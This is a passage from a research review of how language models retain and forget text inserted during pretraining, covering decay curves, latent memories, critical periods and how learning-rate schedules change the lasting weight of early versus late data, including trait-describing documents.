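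The decay constant a is the share of the original gain that the model loses each time t grows tenfold, and t₀ is the value of t at which the remaining gain reaches zero. Chang and colleagues call this relationship a power law, but a true power law would never reach zero.

For exact sentences in identical copies, the 7-billion-parameter model at 500 billion tokens had a decay constant of 0.25 and a point of total loss of 11.02, in units of "log(Tokens)". The logarithm must be base 10, which puts total loss at about 105 billion tokens, or 25,000 steps, because base e would put it at 61,000 tokens, less than 2% of a single batch. On the line these values define, 85% of the gain remains after 10 steps, 60% after 100 and 35% after 1,000. More than half is gone by step 500, about when Banaei and colleagues took their first measurement.

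The point of total loss is much less certain than the early part of the line. The researchers followed the model for only 1,500 steps, or about 6 billion tokens, when the line was still at about 0.3. If the decay constant beyond that point were 0.20 instead of 0.25, total loss would come at about 210 billion tokens. The decay might also level off before reaching zero.

The table gives the decay constants for the 7-billion-parameter model.

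| Copies | Test sentence | 170 billion tokens | 500 billion tokens | 1.5 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Exact | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Identical | Reworded | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Identical | Combination | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrased | Exact | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Paraphrased | Reworded | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Paraphrased | Combination | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

Reworded sentences faded about as fast as exact ones. Combinations faded more slowly in five of the six cases, which suggests that conclusions drawn from a passage last longer than its individual statements. This evidence is weaker, though, because combinations gained the least initially and the straight line fitted them less well.

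The measure also has no held-out passages for comparison. All 120 passages share a style, so a model that has learned the style will seem to have retained some of the facts. *FictionalQA* (2025) reports signs of this problem with another set of invented documents. Training on them improved the models' answers, but some results suggested that the models relied on the documents' general character rather than on particular facts.

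### Training stage, model size and batch size

More pretraining did not make the models learn more from each copy. The 7-billion-parameter model forgot identical copies more slowly at 1.5 trillion tokens, but this was because its learning rate was lower. The advantage disappeared when all three checkpoints trained at the same constant rate. Even the earliest checkpoint of this model was past one Chinchilla multiple, so the experiment provides little evidence about the first part of pretraining.

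In the 1-billion-parameter model's earliest checkpoint, the probabilities fluctuated so much that a straight line explained less than 40% of their variation, and the researchers left out nearly all of its decay constants. They suspect that a model needs a certain amount of pretraining before it can learn facts steadily, and that smaller models need more pretraining.

The larger model gained more from each copy. At 500 billion tokens, the decay constants for exact sentences in identical copies were almost the same in both models (0.24 and 0.25), but the smaller model's line reached zero after about 40 billion tokens and the larger model's after 105 billion. These two token counts are extrapolations, but they agree with the earlier evidence that larger models retain text for longer.

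The researchers also cut the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128. The larger model then gained more from each copy, but its point of total loss fell from 105 billion tokens to 2.8 billion. They conclude that large batches protect against forgetting. Most of this difference comes from counting in tokens, because the smaller batch takes 16 times as many steps to cover the same text. Counted in steps, the point of total loss fell only from about 25,000 to 11,000. This smaller drop is closer to the finding in *Octen-WebGR* that forgetting depended on the learning rates summed over steps.

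### Why rare facts may never accumulate

Chang and colleagues use the point of total loss to explain why language models learn so few facts about obscure subjects. If a fact reappears before the model has completely forgotten the last mention, the gains add up until the model can state the fact. At intervals longer than the point of total loss, each mention starts again from zero, and more training at the same frequency doesn't help. They use the term "learnability threshold" for the longest interval at which a model can still learn a fact.

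The argument doesn't depend on the trace reaching exactly zero. Suppose each mention raises the log-probability by g, and a share r of the accumulated gain is left when the next mention comes. After many mentions, the gain just after a mention approaches

g + gr + gr² + … = g / (1 − r)

With r = 0.9, the gain can reach 10g, but with r = 0.5 it can never exceed 2g. If the model needs a gain of 5g to answer correctly, it will learn only facts for which r is at least 0.8. A small difference in how often facts appear can then determine whether the model ever outputs them, even though some trace of every fact remains.

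The researchers present the threshold as a hypothesis. They inserted passages at only one interval and did not check what the models wrote. They also expect the threshold to vary between facts, since related facts may reinforce one another.

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, also found a sharp frequency threshold but explained it differently. They trained a 70-million-parameter model on web text mixed with 320,000 synthetic biographies. When biographies made up a quarter of the data or less, the model recalled almost none of the details, and accuracy began to rise steadily only above 30%. They then extended a run with 20% biographies to 512 billion tokens. Accuracy was still close to zero, even though each biography had appeared about 3,000 times, or once every 170 million tokens.

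The researchers attribute this to limited capacity. A small model can lower its average loss more by learning patterns in web text than by storing biographies, until the biographies become common enough. Larger models had lower thresholds, which fits this explanation. Models also memorised more biographies when the researchers dropped some so that the rest appeared more often, but forgetting could also explain that result. The experiment doesn't separate the two causes, because a larger share of biographies also shortens the interval between mentions.

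Other evidence also suggests that frequency matters, but it doesn't show a clear threshold. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) reports that models given further pretraining on documents about particular entities learned little about the entities that had been rare in their earlier training data. Several entities were never learned by any model. In *LMEnt* (2025), a model kept learning and forgetting facts throughout pretraining, and frequency alone didn't determine which facts it learned or forgot. It learned the largest share of facts in the last 20,000 steps.

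### What varied wording changes

In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, models forgot paraphrased copies more slowly than identical ones in most cases. But identical copies had raised the probability of the right ending more, even in reworded sentences. By the end, that probability was about the same for both groups, so paraphrasing made little difference to the final result.

Other tests show a clearer benefit from paraphrasing. Wei and colleagues trained two more *Hubble* models in which every copy of a biography was a different paraphrase. The 8-billion-parameter model picked the missing detail 89% of the time when given the rest of a biography, compared with 100% after training on identical copies. But when the prompt gave only the person's name, the model trained on paraphrases was more accurate, at least for biographies with many copies. The 1-billion-parameter version could not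 write out the details, so the benefit may depend on model size.

After training on paraphrased exam questions, both models answered the original multiple-choice questions no better than chance. They may have been unable to handle the format, since an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same amount of text without insertions scored only 28%, compared with 25% for guessing.

*Octen-WebGR* describes a more tightly controlled comparison with the search model. Two versions of the model each received 16 training examples for each of 3.8 million web addresses, at the same positions in the run. One version was trained on two search queries per address, repeated eight times each, and the other on 16 different queries, used once each.

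| Queries tested | Before training | Two queries, eight times each | 16 queries, once each |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two repeated queries | 8.2% | 79.3% | 24.5% |
| Unseen queries for the same addresses | 12.0% | 18.6% | 30.6% |

The percentages show how often the model ranked the right address first. Repetition taught the model those two queries very well but helped much less with new ones. Most of the unseen queries resembled one of the 16 training queries, but varied training also raised accuracy on those that didn't, from 6.8% to 14.0%. The test compares only final accuracy, so it can't show whether varied queries helped the model learn more at first or retain more of what it learned.

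Too much repetition can make a model worse at answering new questions. When the developers trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on each query 16 times instead of 2, its accuracy rose from 20.5% to 67.4% on trained queries but fell from 17.9% to 14.5% on unseen ones. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* reports a similar split in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained for 100 passes over the same documents. Perplexity fell and then levelled off, while factual recall peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed.

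### How later facts affect earlier ones

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught the open 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts, one after another, such as a metal that melts when it gets colder. In one version of the experiment, the model trained on each fact as a statement repeated in two fixed formats. In the other, it trained on 24 varied examples of each fact, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences.

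After training on the last fact, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen with repeated statements, and 46% with varied examples. A second experiment suggests that this difference has a cause other than varied examples making a fact harder to forget. The researchers taught the model one fact and then ten others, and changed the training format of the first fact and of the later ones separately. The table shows how many questions about the first fact the model still answered correctly.

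| Training on the first fact | Ten later facts as repeated statements | Ten later facts as varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Varied examples for the later facts raised retention by 37.6 percentage points on average, while the format of the first fact made no clear difference. This fits the idea that forgetting depends heavily on the text that follows. Update size may also explain part of the result, because training on one repeated sentence moved the parameters further overall than training on varied examples. The experiment fine-tuned on one fact at a time, which is far narrower than training on a pretraining batch with thousands of unrelated documents.

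### Facts that are stored but out of reach

O'Neill and colleagues also looked at what remained of facts the model could no longer use. With repeated statements, there were 54 cases in which the model failed every question about a fact after the twentieth one. In the median case, the statement kept 69% of its original gain in log-probability. About 69% of the wrong answers contained content from a fact the model had learned later. The later facts seem to have displaced the right answers without erasing most of the trace left by the original statements.

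The evidence is indirect. The researchers tracked only one statement per fact and did not show that the lost answers could be recovered. The training also lowered accuracy on unrelated tests from 81% to 62%, even when the examples were varied.

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) show more directly that a lost fact can come back. They pretrained a transformer on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, then fine-tuned it on new biographies that overlapped only with B. Recall of A collapsed, partly recovered as fine-tuning continued, and then declined slowly. The model never saw A again, so the recovery must have come from information that survived the collapse.

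The researchers explain this with a small network that stores each fact as a link between a subject and an answer. The vector for subject i is

kᵢ = √α · μ + √(1 − α) · eᵢ

where μ is common to all subjects, eᵢ is specific to one, and α sets how much they have in common. The answers for A come from one half of the vocabulary, and those for B and the new facts come from the other half. At first, nearly every new fact pushes the network towards B's half. Because all subjects share μ, this push also moves the internal representations of the old facts, at a speed proportional to α. The answers for A lose out to those in the other half, but the differences between the facts in A stay mostly intact.

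The network also rescales every representation to a fixed length, as language models do, so a large common shift shrinks the differences between facts. Once the network has learned the new facts individually, the shift interferes with them too, so training reverses it and the facts in A become accessible again. But small changes to the representations of individual facts keep building up and cause the slow, lasting decline.

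Removing the common shift prevented the collapse in the transformer. In a pretrained language model, removing a single direction from each weight update restored recall of old facts. But when the new biographies overlapped with both A and B, recall of both sets declined slowly and steadily rather than collapsing. Ordinary pretraining text is probably closer to this case, because its documents push the model in many different directions. A model is more likely to lose access to facts suddenly but reversibly when it trains on a narrow set of similar examples, as it may during fine-tuning.

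## Does early text leave effects after its wording is forgotten?

Early text can still affect a model that no longer reproduces it. A trace of the text may remain in the parameters and resurface under the right conditions. Early training may also change how the model learns from later text, even if no trace of any particular document remains. There is good evidence of hidden traces, though mostly over fairly short stretches of training. The evidence that early data shapes later learning comes from experiments that changed a whole phase of training, so it is weak evidence about the effects of a few documents.

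### Text that disappears and comes back

In *Uncovering Latent Memories*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2024) followed individual training sequences through part of the pretraining of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. They gave the model the first 32 tokens of a sequence, let it write the next 64, and counted the changes needed to turn its output into the original text. They repeated this every 1,000 steps from step 10,000 to just before step 20,000. They left out sequences that their search found more than once.

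The number of errors on these sequences went up and down without a trend, whereas steady forgetting should have made it rise. The model recovered sequences about as often as it lost them. The researchers call a sequence a latent memory if the model can't reproduce it at one checkpoint but can at a later one, without training on it again in between.

The researchers tested whether the earlier model already contained these sequences by adding small random changes to its parameters 200 times and keeping the best result for each sequence. The altered models reproduced the latent memories about as well as the step-19,000 model did. This didn't work for sequences that the model never reproduced or hadn't yet trained on. Random noise contains no information about a text, so the information must already have been in the parameters.

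These memories probably never went away. The model always output its most probable token. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that it gives the right word a probability of 0.41 and a wrong one 0.42. A tiny change in the parameters can reverse their order, and the rest of the passage may then become correct too, because each word depends on the words before it. The passage's log-likelihood would hardly change. Duan and colleagues found that latent memories had a much lower loss than other sequences, even while the model was getting them wrong.

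The sequences may not be typical, though. The published examples include an open-access licence notice, an automatic message from Ubuntu chat channels and a blog disclaimer. The search for repeats counted only matches of at least 30 tokens, so the model may have trained on many near-copies that the search missed. The test covered only about 21 billion tokens, or one Chinchilla multiple for this model. Bordt and colleagues still saw a clear effect after one multiple of clean text, so the two results are compatible.

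Later text can help a model reproduce earlier text it had forgotten. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025), Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia text containing real email addresses, each occurring exactly once. At regular checkpoints, they prompted the model with 25,000 random snippets of web text and searched its output for the addresses. Some addresses appeared, disappeared and then reappeared after the model trained on text that overlapped with them.

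The model first produced other addresses well after it had trained on them. The researchers found 177 such cases and retrained the model over the stretch before each address appeared, this time without text that contained the names in those addresses. The model then produced only 10 of the addresses, or 6%. Some would probably have been lost after any change to the data, since in a smaller test with four addresses, the model produced them in only 36% of trials when retrained on different text. But 6% is much lower than 36%, which suggests that the overlapping names mattered. The researchers didn't run this test on addresses that the model had produced and then forgotten, so the role of overlapping text is less certain for those.

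In *Retentive or Forgetful?* (2023), Cao, Tang and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, on 23 types of facts, one type at a time. Its memory of one type sometimes collapsed, then quickly recovered when the model trained on an unrelated type. This resembles the recovery of old biographies in the experiment by Palit and colleagues.

### Traces of when a model learned something

A model can also retain information about the order of its training data. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on six sets of questions and answers about famous people, one set after another. They replaced the names with random aliases so that the model couldn't use what it had already learned about them.

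The researchers then looked at the model's activations, the internal values it computes while processing a prompt. A linear probe (a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of these values) could tell aliases in the first set from those in the last with more than 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The probe worked on aliases it had not been trained on. The average activations for the six sets lay along a line in the order of training, and training the model on an old set again moved that set's average to the recent end of the line.

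Next, the researchers trained the model for 30 more passes on all six sets mixed together. The model saw each set equally often, and nothing in this training rewarded treating them differently. The probe's accuracy fell to about 63%. In a version with more natural wording, it fell from about 80% to about 60%. A weak trace of the original order therefore survived the mixed training.

This doesn't show that a forgotten document leaves such a trace, because the mixed training kept repeating the same facts. The trace also seems to be tied to the person rather than to particular examples. When the researchers put every alias in both of two training stages but asked different questions in each, a probe could tell which stage a question came from with only about 60% accuracy, and mixed training removed that signal completely. The probes also don't show that a model normally uses the information,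 although it can learn to. After extra fine-tuning, a model trained in two stages named the right stage for 79.8% of aliases not covered by that fine-tuning.

### Do the earliest memories last longest?

Leybzon and Kervadec (2024), in *Learning, Forgetting, Remembering*, found that sequences memorised very early in training tend to stay memorised. They tested 112 checkpoints of OLMo-7B on the openings of about 1.2 million documents from its training data. A sequence counted as memorised if the model, given 32 tokens, reproduced the next 32 exactly.

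The model had memorised 3,096 sequences by step 5,000, 0.9% of the way through training. Only 188 (6%) were no longer memorised when training ended. The model reproduced nearly half of the 3,096 at every checkpoint in the last 80% of training, compared with only about 20% of the sequences memorised at the tenth checkpoint. The researchers suggest that early memories "crystallise", and tentatively advise developers to put sensitive data in the middle of training.

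But the researchers didn't have OLMo's training order, so they couldn't check whether the model had seen those 3,096 sequences by step 5,000. If the order was random, the model had seen only about 11,000 of the 1.2 million by then. Memorising 3,096 of those would mean a rate of 28%, compared with 2.2% for all the sequences in the finished model. More likely, many of the 3,096 were stock phrases that occur all over the corpus or are easy to guess. The researchers had removed duplicates within their sample, but not sequences with further copies elsewhere in the training data. Text like this is easy to memorise early, and later copies reinforce it.

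Experiments that control placement avoid this problem. Wei and colleagues inserted the same texts into different parts of training, so differences in difficulty can't explain why their model forgot the early ones. For ordinary documents, their advice to put sensitive data early is therefore better supported. Leybzon and Kervadec say their study can't prove that order has an effect, and that controlled experiments would be needed to do so.

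The first 1% of training could still have a special effect, because a quarter of a run is a much longer window. But earlier evidence cited by Bordt and colleagues suggests that models forget what they learn at the very start especially fast.

### Critical periods

In animals, a critical period is a time early in life when missing or distorted experience does lasting harm. For example, kittens that grow up with one eye covered may never see properly with it. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, looked for something similar in image classifiers. They first trained networks on blurred pictures, then gave every network another 160 passes through the data with sharp pictures.

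If the blur lasted longer than the first 40 to 60 passes, the network never caught up, and its final error rate was up to three times as high. When the researchers blurred the pictures for just 40 passes, the blur did the most harm if it began around pass 30, while the network was still improving quickly, and had little or no effect if it began later in training.

The damage also depended on the kind of distortion. Turning the pictures upside down or shuffling the labels did no lasting harm. Replacing the pictures with pure noise did less damage than blurring them, probably because the network learned nothing about pictures from noise but learned from blurred ones to expect no fine detail.

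The damage isn't always permanent. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated the main experiment and found that resetting the learning rate to its starting value after the blurred phase nearly closed the gap. In the usual setup, the learning rate is much lower by the time the network sees sharp pictures, so the network can't change much. A falling rate can't fully explain critical periods, because Achille and colleagues also found one with a constant rate. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reports similar behaviour in much simpler networks, so critical periods don't depend on the details of image classifiers.

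The analogy with language models is limited because blurring changed every picture the network saw, whereas inserted documents make up a small part of otherwise normal text. The lasting damage also came from changes to basic visual features, but networks recovered easily from higher-level changes. The results in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (2024) fit the familiar facts that text models readily forget earlier training and that learning one language helps them with another. People show nearly the opposite pattern, because a second language gets harder to learn with age.

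Speech models provide a closer parallel. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, trained speech recognition models on one language and then switched them abruptly to another, like a child adopted abroad. A model switched from German to French soon lost its ability to recognize German. After 4,000 steps, its accuracy at predicting the next piece of a German word was 25.9%, about the same as when it received scrambled sound. It eventually performed as well on French as a model trained only on French.

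Even so, the model's lowest layers, which process basic features of sound, still responded to German a little more like those of a German model. This similarity stopped fading after about 15,000 steps of training on French. Models relearned a lost language 14% faster than models that had never learned it, and the advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced the lowest layers with those of a model that had never learned the language. Part of the effect was not specific to German, since early training in English also left some similarity to a German model. The lost language made up the whole first phase of training, so a small set of documents would presumably have a much weaker effect.

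### Do models get worse at learning new facts?

If training gradually makes a model less able to learn, early text has an advantage simply because it comes first. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay During Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, studied this with checkpoints of two OLMo models. Part of each layer in such a model computes a weighted sum,

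output = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c_m v_m

where the vectors v are stored in the parameters and the weights c depend on the text. The researchers measured how evenly the model spreads its average weights over these vectors:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is vector i's share of the total weight. Knowledge entropy is the sum of H over all layers. It fell throughout pretraining, which means the weight became concentrated on fewer vectors. Because vectors with larger weights also receive larger updates, new facts should then repeatedly overwrite the same few vectors.

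To test the consequences, the researchers trained checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter model on about 210 million tokens of medical abstracts, mixed with invented passages like those Chang and colleagues used. The table shows how much the model improved on the invented facts and how much accuracy it lost on six general tests, both as percentages of its starting score.

| Pretraining steps completed | Gain on new facts, learning rate 0.0004 | Loss on general tests, 0.0004 | Gain on new facts, 0.0001 | Loss on general tests, 0.0001 |
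|---|---|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 25.2 | 10.5 | 21.6 | 2.4 |
| 369,000 | 24.8 | 12.9 | 23.0 | 3.2 |
| 554,000 | 21.4 | 17.0 | 23.7 | 4.6 |
| 738,000 | 18.8 | 19.5 | 22.6 | 7.3 |

At the higher learning rate, later checkpoints learned less and forgot more. At the lower rate, they no longer learned less, but they still forgot more. Part of the problem may therefore be the sudden return to a high learning rate after pretraining had lowered it. This would fit Chang and colleagues' finding that their models learned the same amount from each copy as pretraining went on, since those models continued their normal training.

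Knowledge entropy may still be part of the cause. When Kim and colleagues strengthened the least active half of the vectors in the final checkpoint, the model learned more and forgot less. But it did worse than an earlier checkpoint with the same knowledge entropy, so something else must have changed too.

The effect of pretraining probably also reverses at some point, as a model may first need some pretraining to store facts well and then slowly become less flexible. Cao and colleagues found that models with random starting parameters kept forgetting facts no matter how often they saw them, while pretrained models gradually retained them, and longer pretraining improved retention. In Pythia, which trained on about a tenth as much text as OLMo, Kim and colleagues saw learning improve rather than decline as pretraining went on.

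These effects don't depend on what the early text was about. Any long period of training might produce them, so they can't show that a particular set of early documents shapes what the model learns later.

### Does the content of early training matter?

To isolate the effects of early text, researchers have to change the early data and keep the later data the same. Harwani and Zheng (2026) did this in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* and report a "primacy bias", where early training on one kind of data makes a model worse at learning another.

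In one experiment, researchers first trained small image classifiers on pictures with random labels, then for four times as long on pictures with mostly correct labels. Narrow networks ended up clearly less accurate than networks trained on correct labels from the start, but the gap nearly vanished in wide networks. The harm remained even though the networks had mostly forgotten the random labels. One possible reason width mattered is that wide networks used different units for the two tasks, while narrow ones had to reuse the same units.

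The researchers then trained language models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters. In the first half of training, each model trained on either English or one other kind of text (code, mathematics, German or Finnish). In the second half, all the models trained on a mix of 75% English and 25% other text. At every size, the models that started with the other text ended up worse at predicting English.

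This is much weaker evidence than the image experiment, because the models that started with English also trained on more of it. In the 1-billion-parameter runs, those models took 75,250 steps on English, compared with 32,250 for the others. The researchers consider each half long enough for the models to converge, but the largest models trained on only about 1.4 bytes of text per parameter, so more English would probably have helped them at any point in training. A fairer control would be a model that trained only on the second half. The support for the title's claim about large models also comes mainly from the image classifiers, since the harm in language models appeared at all three sizes.

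The proposed remedy has a similar problem. Replacing 30% of all training steps with English text from the later phase reduced the harm, but by the schedule described, it also gave the models about 50% more English steps. However, the models improved on both kinds of text together, which suggests that mixing the data earlier was useful in itself.

*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that adding a small share of post-training data to pretraining helped models retain what they learned in post-training through later fine-tuning.

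Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence that early data can matter more than late data, in *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*. Before normal pretraining, they trained models with 135 and 360 million parameters on sequences that describe adding items to a pile and removing the top one. The models had to work out what was left. For example, after adding A and B, removing the top item and adding C, the pile contains A and C. These sequences made up only about 1% of the training tokens.

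After pretraining on English, the models trained on the exercise were no better at predicting text than models trained without it. But when the researchers fine-tuned both kinds on questions that take several steps of reasoning, the models trained on the exercise scored up to 3.9 points higher on a 100-point measure of overlap with the correct answer. The gains came mainly from questions where each step depends on the one before. A similar exercise in which items leave in the order they arrived didn't help, so the benefit came from something specific in the early data.

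The exercise helped much more when it came before the English text than when it was mixed in, and it gave no benefit when it came after pretraining. Wei and colleagues found the reverse for memorised text. A forgetting curve for the exercise would not have predicted the effect of placement, because the benefit was in how the models learned from the English text that followed.

The main experiments trained models for about one Chinchilla multiple after the exercise, which is too short to show that the effect is permanent. In another study, cited in the same paper, early abstract training still helped after about 20 multiples. The exercise also used millions of tokens that all trained the same basic skill, in a phase with no other text, so the result doesn't show that a few early documents in normal prose would have a similar effect.

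## What do the forgetting curves predict for documents that describe a trait?

If a trait fades the way a text does, documents that describe it should have little effect if the model sees them at the start of pretraining, and much more if it sees them late but before the learning rate has fallen too far. This is an inference, because the forgetting experiments tracked sentences, facts and test questions, whereas a model would learn a trait from thousands of varied documents. Working out the predictions before looking at any trait experiment is worthwhile because almost any result is easy to explain afterwards.

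### The sums for four placements

The earlier example run has 100,000 steps, a weight decay of 0.1, and a learning rate of 0.0003 that falls linearly to zero over the last 20% of steps. Developers with a fixed set of trait documents could put the whole set into one tenth of the run or spread it evenly across all of it.

As before, the final weight of an update is its learning rate as a share of the peak times exp(−λΛ), where Λ is the sum of all later learning rates. Averaged over one tenth of the run, this comes to

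average weight = [exp(−λΛ_end) − exp(−λΛ_start)] / 0.3

Λ_start and Λ_end are the values of Λ at the start and end of that tenth, and 0.3 is the weight decay times the peak rate times 10,000 steps. Λ is 27 at the start of the run, 24 after the first tenth, 6 after 70%, 3 after 80%, 0.75 after 90% and 0 at the end. So:

- first tenth: (e^−2.4 − e^−2.7) / 0.3 = (0.0907 − 0.0672) / 0.3 ≈ 0.08
- 70% to 80% of the run: (e^−0.3 − e^−0.6) / 0.3 = (0.7408 − 0.5488) / 0.3 ≈ 0.64
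- last tenth: (1 − e^−0.075) / 0.3 = (1 − 0.9277) / 0.3 ≈ 0.24
- spread evenly: (1 − e^−2.7) / 3 ≈ 0.31

The same documents would therefore have about eight times as much weight just before the learning rate falls as at the beginning. The exact timing matters little, since documents placed between 80% and 90% of the way through training have a weight of 0.62. Spreading the documents evenly across training gives them more weight than putting them all in the last tenth or in any one of the first five tenths.

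These figures depend heavily on the learning rate schedule. The table shows the same calculation for a constant learning rate and for one that falls linearly to zero from the first step.

| Placement | Rate falls over last 20% | Constant rate | Rate falls throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tenth | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Spread evenly | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| 70% to 80% | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Last tenth | 0.24 | 0.86 | 0.05 |

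With a constant learning rate, the last tenth of pretraining has about 15 times the weight of the first, but if the rate falls throughout, the first tenth has five times the weight of the last. If early trait documents work better than late ones in an experiment, the learning rate schedule may therefore be the only reason.

The weights account for weight decay and the size of each update, but not for minimizer drift, the tendency of old updates to stop helping as the rest of the model changes. Adding the drift term from Bergsma and colleagues to the first column, with the same invented exponent of 5 as before, reduces the first tenth to almost zero and makes the last tenth about 1.8 times as high as the tenth from 70% to 80%. For text, the firmer prediction is that the earliest placement does worst. Whether the end beats the stretch just before the learning rate falls depends on how strong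 the drift is.

The sums also assume that effects add up, so that twice as many documents at the same average weight have twice the effect. In the OLMo 2 experiment, the effect on log-likelihood grew in proportion to the number of copies, up to 32. Scores on a behavioural test can't keep growing like that, because a model can choose the better option at most 100% of the time. If an average weight of 0.2 (again an invented number) were enough for the highest possible score, every placement in the first column except the first tenth would get that score. Trait documents that make up 1% of all training tokens, as in the work of Tice and colleagues, might well be enough to hide differences between placements in this way.

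### From single documents to a shared effect

Most forgetting curves show how much a model retains of one particular text. In the OLMo 2 experiment, training on some papers also improved the model's prediction of others, which is closer to the intended effect of trait documents.

Banaei and colleagues found that unused scientific papers gained 0.0421 nats per token, more than the 0.0232 that an inserted paper gained from its own presence in the data. A separate pool of unused papers gained 0.0440, but unused Wikipedia pages gained only 0.0107 and Stack Exchange posts 0.0066. The largest gain was therefore in scientific papers, which made up about 90% of the inserted tokens. Among the other sources, the gain didn't consistently increase with the amount inserted.

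Nearly two thirds of an inserted paper's total gain therefore came from the other insertions. The researchers inserted roughly 7,000 copies of scientific papers, so if every copy contributed equally, each one added about 0.000006 nats per token to the gain on unrelated papers, around one four-thousandth of what it added on its own text. A single trait document would likewise do almost nothing for the trait, and its forgetting curve would mostly describe the gain on the document's own text, which doesn't matter for the trait.

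The two models ran on different numbers of processors and with slightly different software, which may have caused some of the spillover. But the gain was concentrated in scientific papers, which suggests that the data caused most of it.

How fast a model forgets the shared part is unknown. The published curves leave it out because they compare each inserted document with its partner. The researchers scored the unused documents at every checkpoint, so they could plot the shared effect over time. But that plot would be hard to read as a forgetting curve, because new papers were inserted throughout the run. A clean measurement would need a run in which the insertions stop early.

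General familiarity with scientific writing could fade more slowly or more quickly than memory of one paper's wording. Later papers in the ordinary data can renew the familiarity, while hardly anything renews the wording, so the familiarity would last longer. But the control model also learns from those later papers, so the gap between the two models may close even if neither forgets anything. In a trait experiment, a shrinking difference from the control could likewise mean that the control has caught up.

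Even a long-lasting spillover in log-likelihood would be only indirect evidence about behaviour, because a model may get better at predicting stories about honest AI systems without becoming more honest.

### Moving a block of code through training

Bergsma and colleagues placed a 5-billion-token block of code-rich text at ten different positions in training, under three learning rate schedules. This experiment tests a broad skill, which is more like a trait than a single fact is. GitHub text made up 30% of the block and was absent from the other 45 billion training tokens.

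The weights correctly predict the best position for one of these schedules but not for another. The reported settings imply that the average in the AdamW formula spanned only about a tenth of the run, so old updates shrank much faster than in the example above. When the learning rate dropped to 1% of its peak after 70% of training, the tenth just before the drop had by far the largest weight, and the best position was before the drop. When the rate fell linearly to zero, the weights were largest between 60% and 80% of training and the last tenth ranked seventh, but in the experiment the last tenth was best. The training re-evaluation curve, which also reflects drift, correctly predicted the last tenth.

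All 30 placements beat a model that received no code-rich block. This is surprising for the first tenth, because its updates had shrunk to less than 1% of their original size under every schedule, and drift should have made them even less useful. Some of what the model learned from early code must have lasted in a way the weights don't capture, perhaps because ordinary text kept exercising part of the same skill. But loss is a sensitive measure, and even a small trace of GitHub code can help a model a lot if it has never seen any.

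Spreading the code evenly over the run worked better than any placement except the best one. This fits poorly with the assumption that effects add up, under which even spreading would equal the average of the ten placements. An average can exceed nine of ten values only if the tenth is much higher. Diminishing returns are a more natural explanation, since a model probably learns less from the fifth billion tokens of similar text in a row than from the first. The predicted weight of 0.31 may therefore understate how well evenly spread trait documents would do.

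The code helped most in the same tenth of pretraining in which replacing ordinary text most harmed the prediction of ordinary text.

Bergsma and colleagues then tested a smaller share of special data in a larger model, which had 3.9 billion parameters and had finished training on 900 billion tokens. They trained it on another 18 billion tokens, including 1.3 billion with extra mathematics. Placing the mathematical data halfway through this additional training worked better than placing it at the end, at all three peak learning rates they tried. But at the highest rate, even the halfway placement left the model worse at mathematical text than it was before the additional training.

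### How much the schedule changes the answer

More than 250 runs in *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) support the reversal in the table above. In one set, models with 630 million parameters trained on 200 billion tokens of web text and then on 21 billion more that included a fixed amount of mathematics. When the learning rate fell throughout this second phase, mixing the mathematics in early gave better results on mathematical text than saving it for the end, but saving it for the end was best when the rate was constant.

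The researchers also varied when the learning rate began to fall. In all 19 comparisons, the best schedule kept the rate high for most of the period containing mathematics and lowered it only over the last 10% to 40%. On this evidence, developers who want a trait to last would introduce the documents well before the rate falls and keep including them as it falls.

Two other results fit this advice. In *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), raising the share of carefully selected data over the last 10% of training helped when the learning rate had stayed high until then, but slightly lowered scores on a cosine schedule. The developers suspect that the learning rate was too low by then. Luo et al., in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, found a similar conflict between learning rate decay and sorting training data from worst to best. When they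 lowered the rate less and averaged the last few checkpoints, sorted data beat random order by an average of 1.64% in 1.5-billion-parameter models.

Results with code also suggest that starting early helps. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, trained small models on 128 billion tokens, varying when code entered the mix and its share of the mix, then fine-tuned them on Python. An 80% share of code gave the best results when introduced early, but did much worse than a 10% share when introduced after 105 billion tokens. Models with 30% code from 84 billion tokens onwards also ended up worse than models with 10% from 42 billion, even though the models that started later saw about 50% more code.

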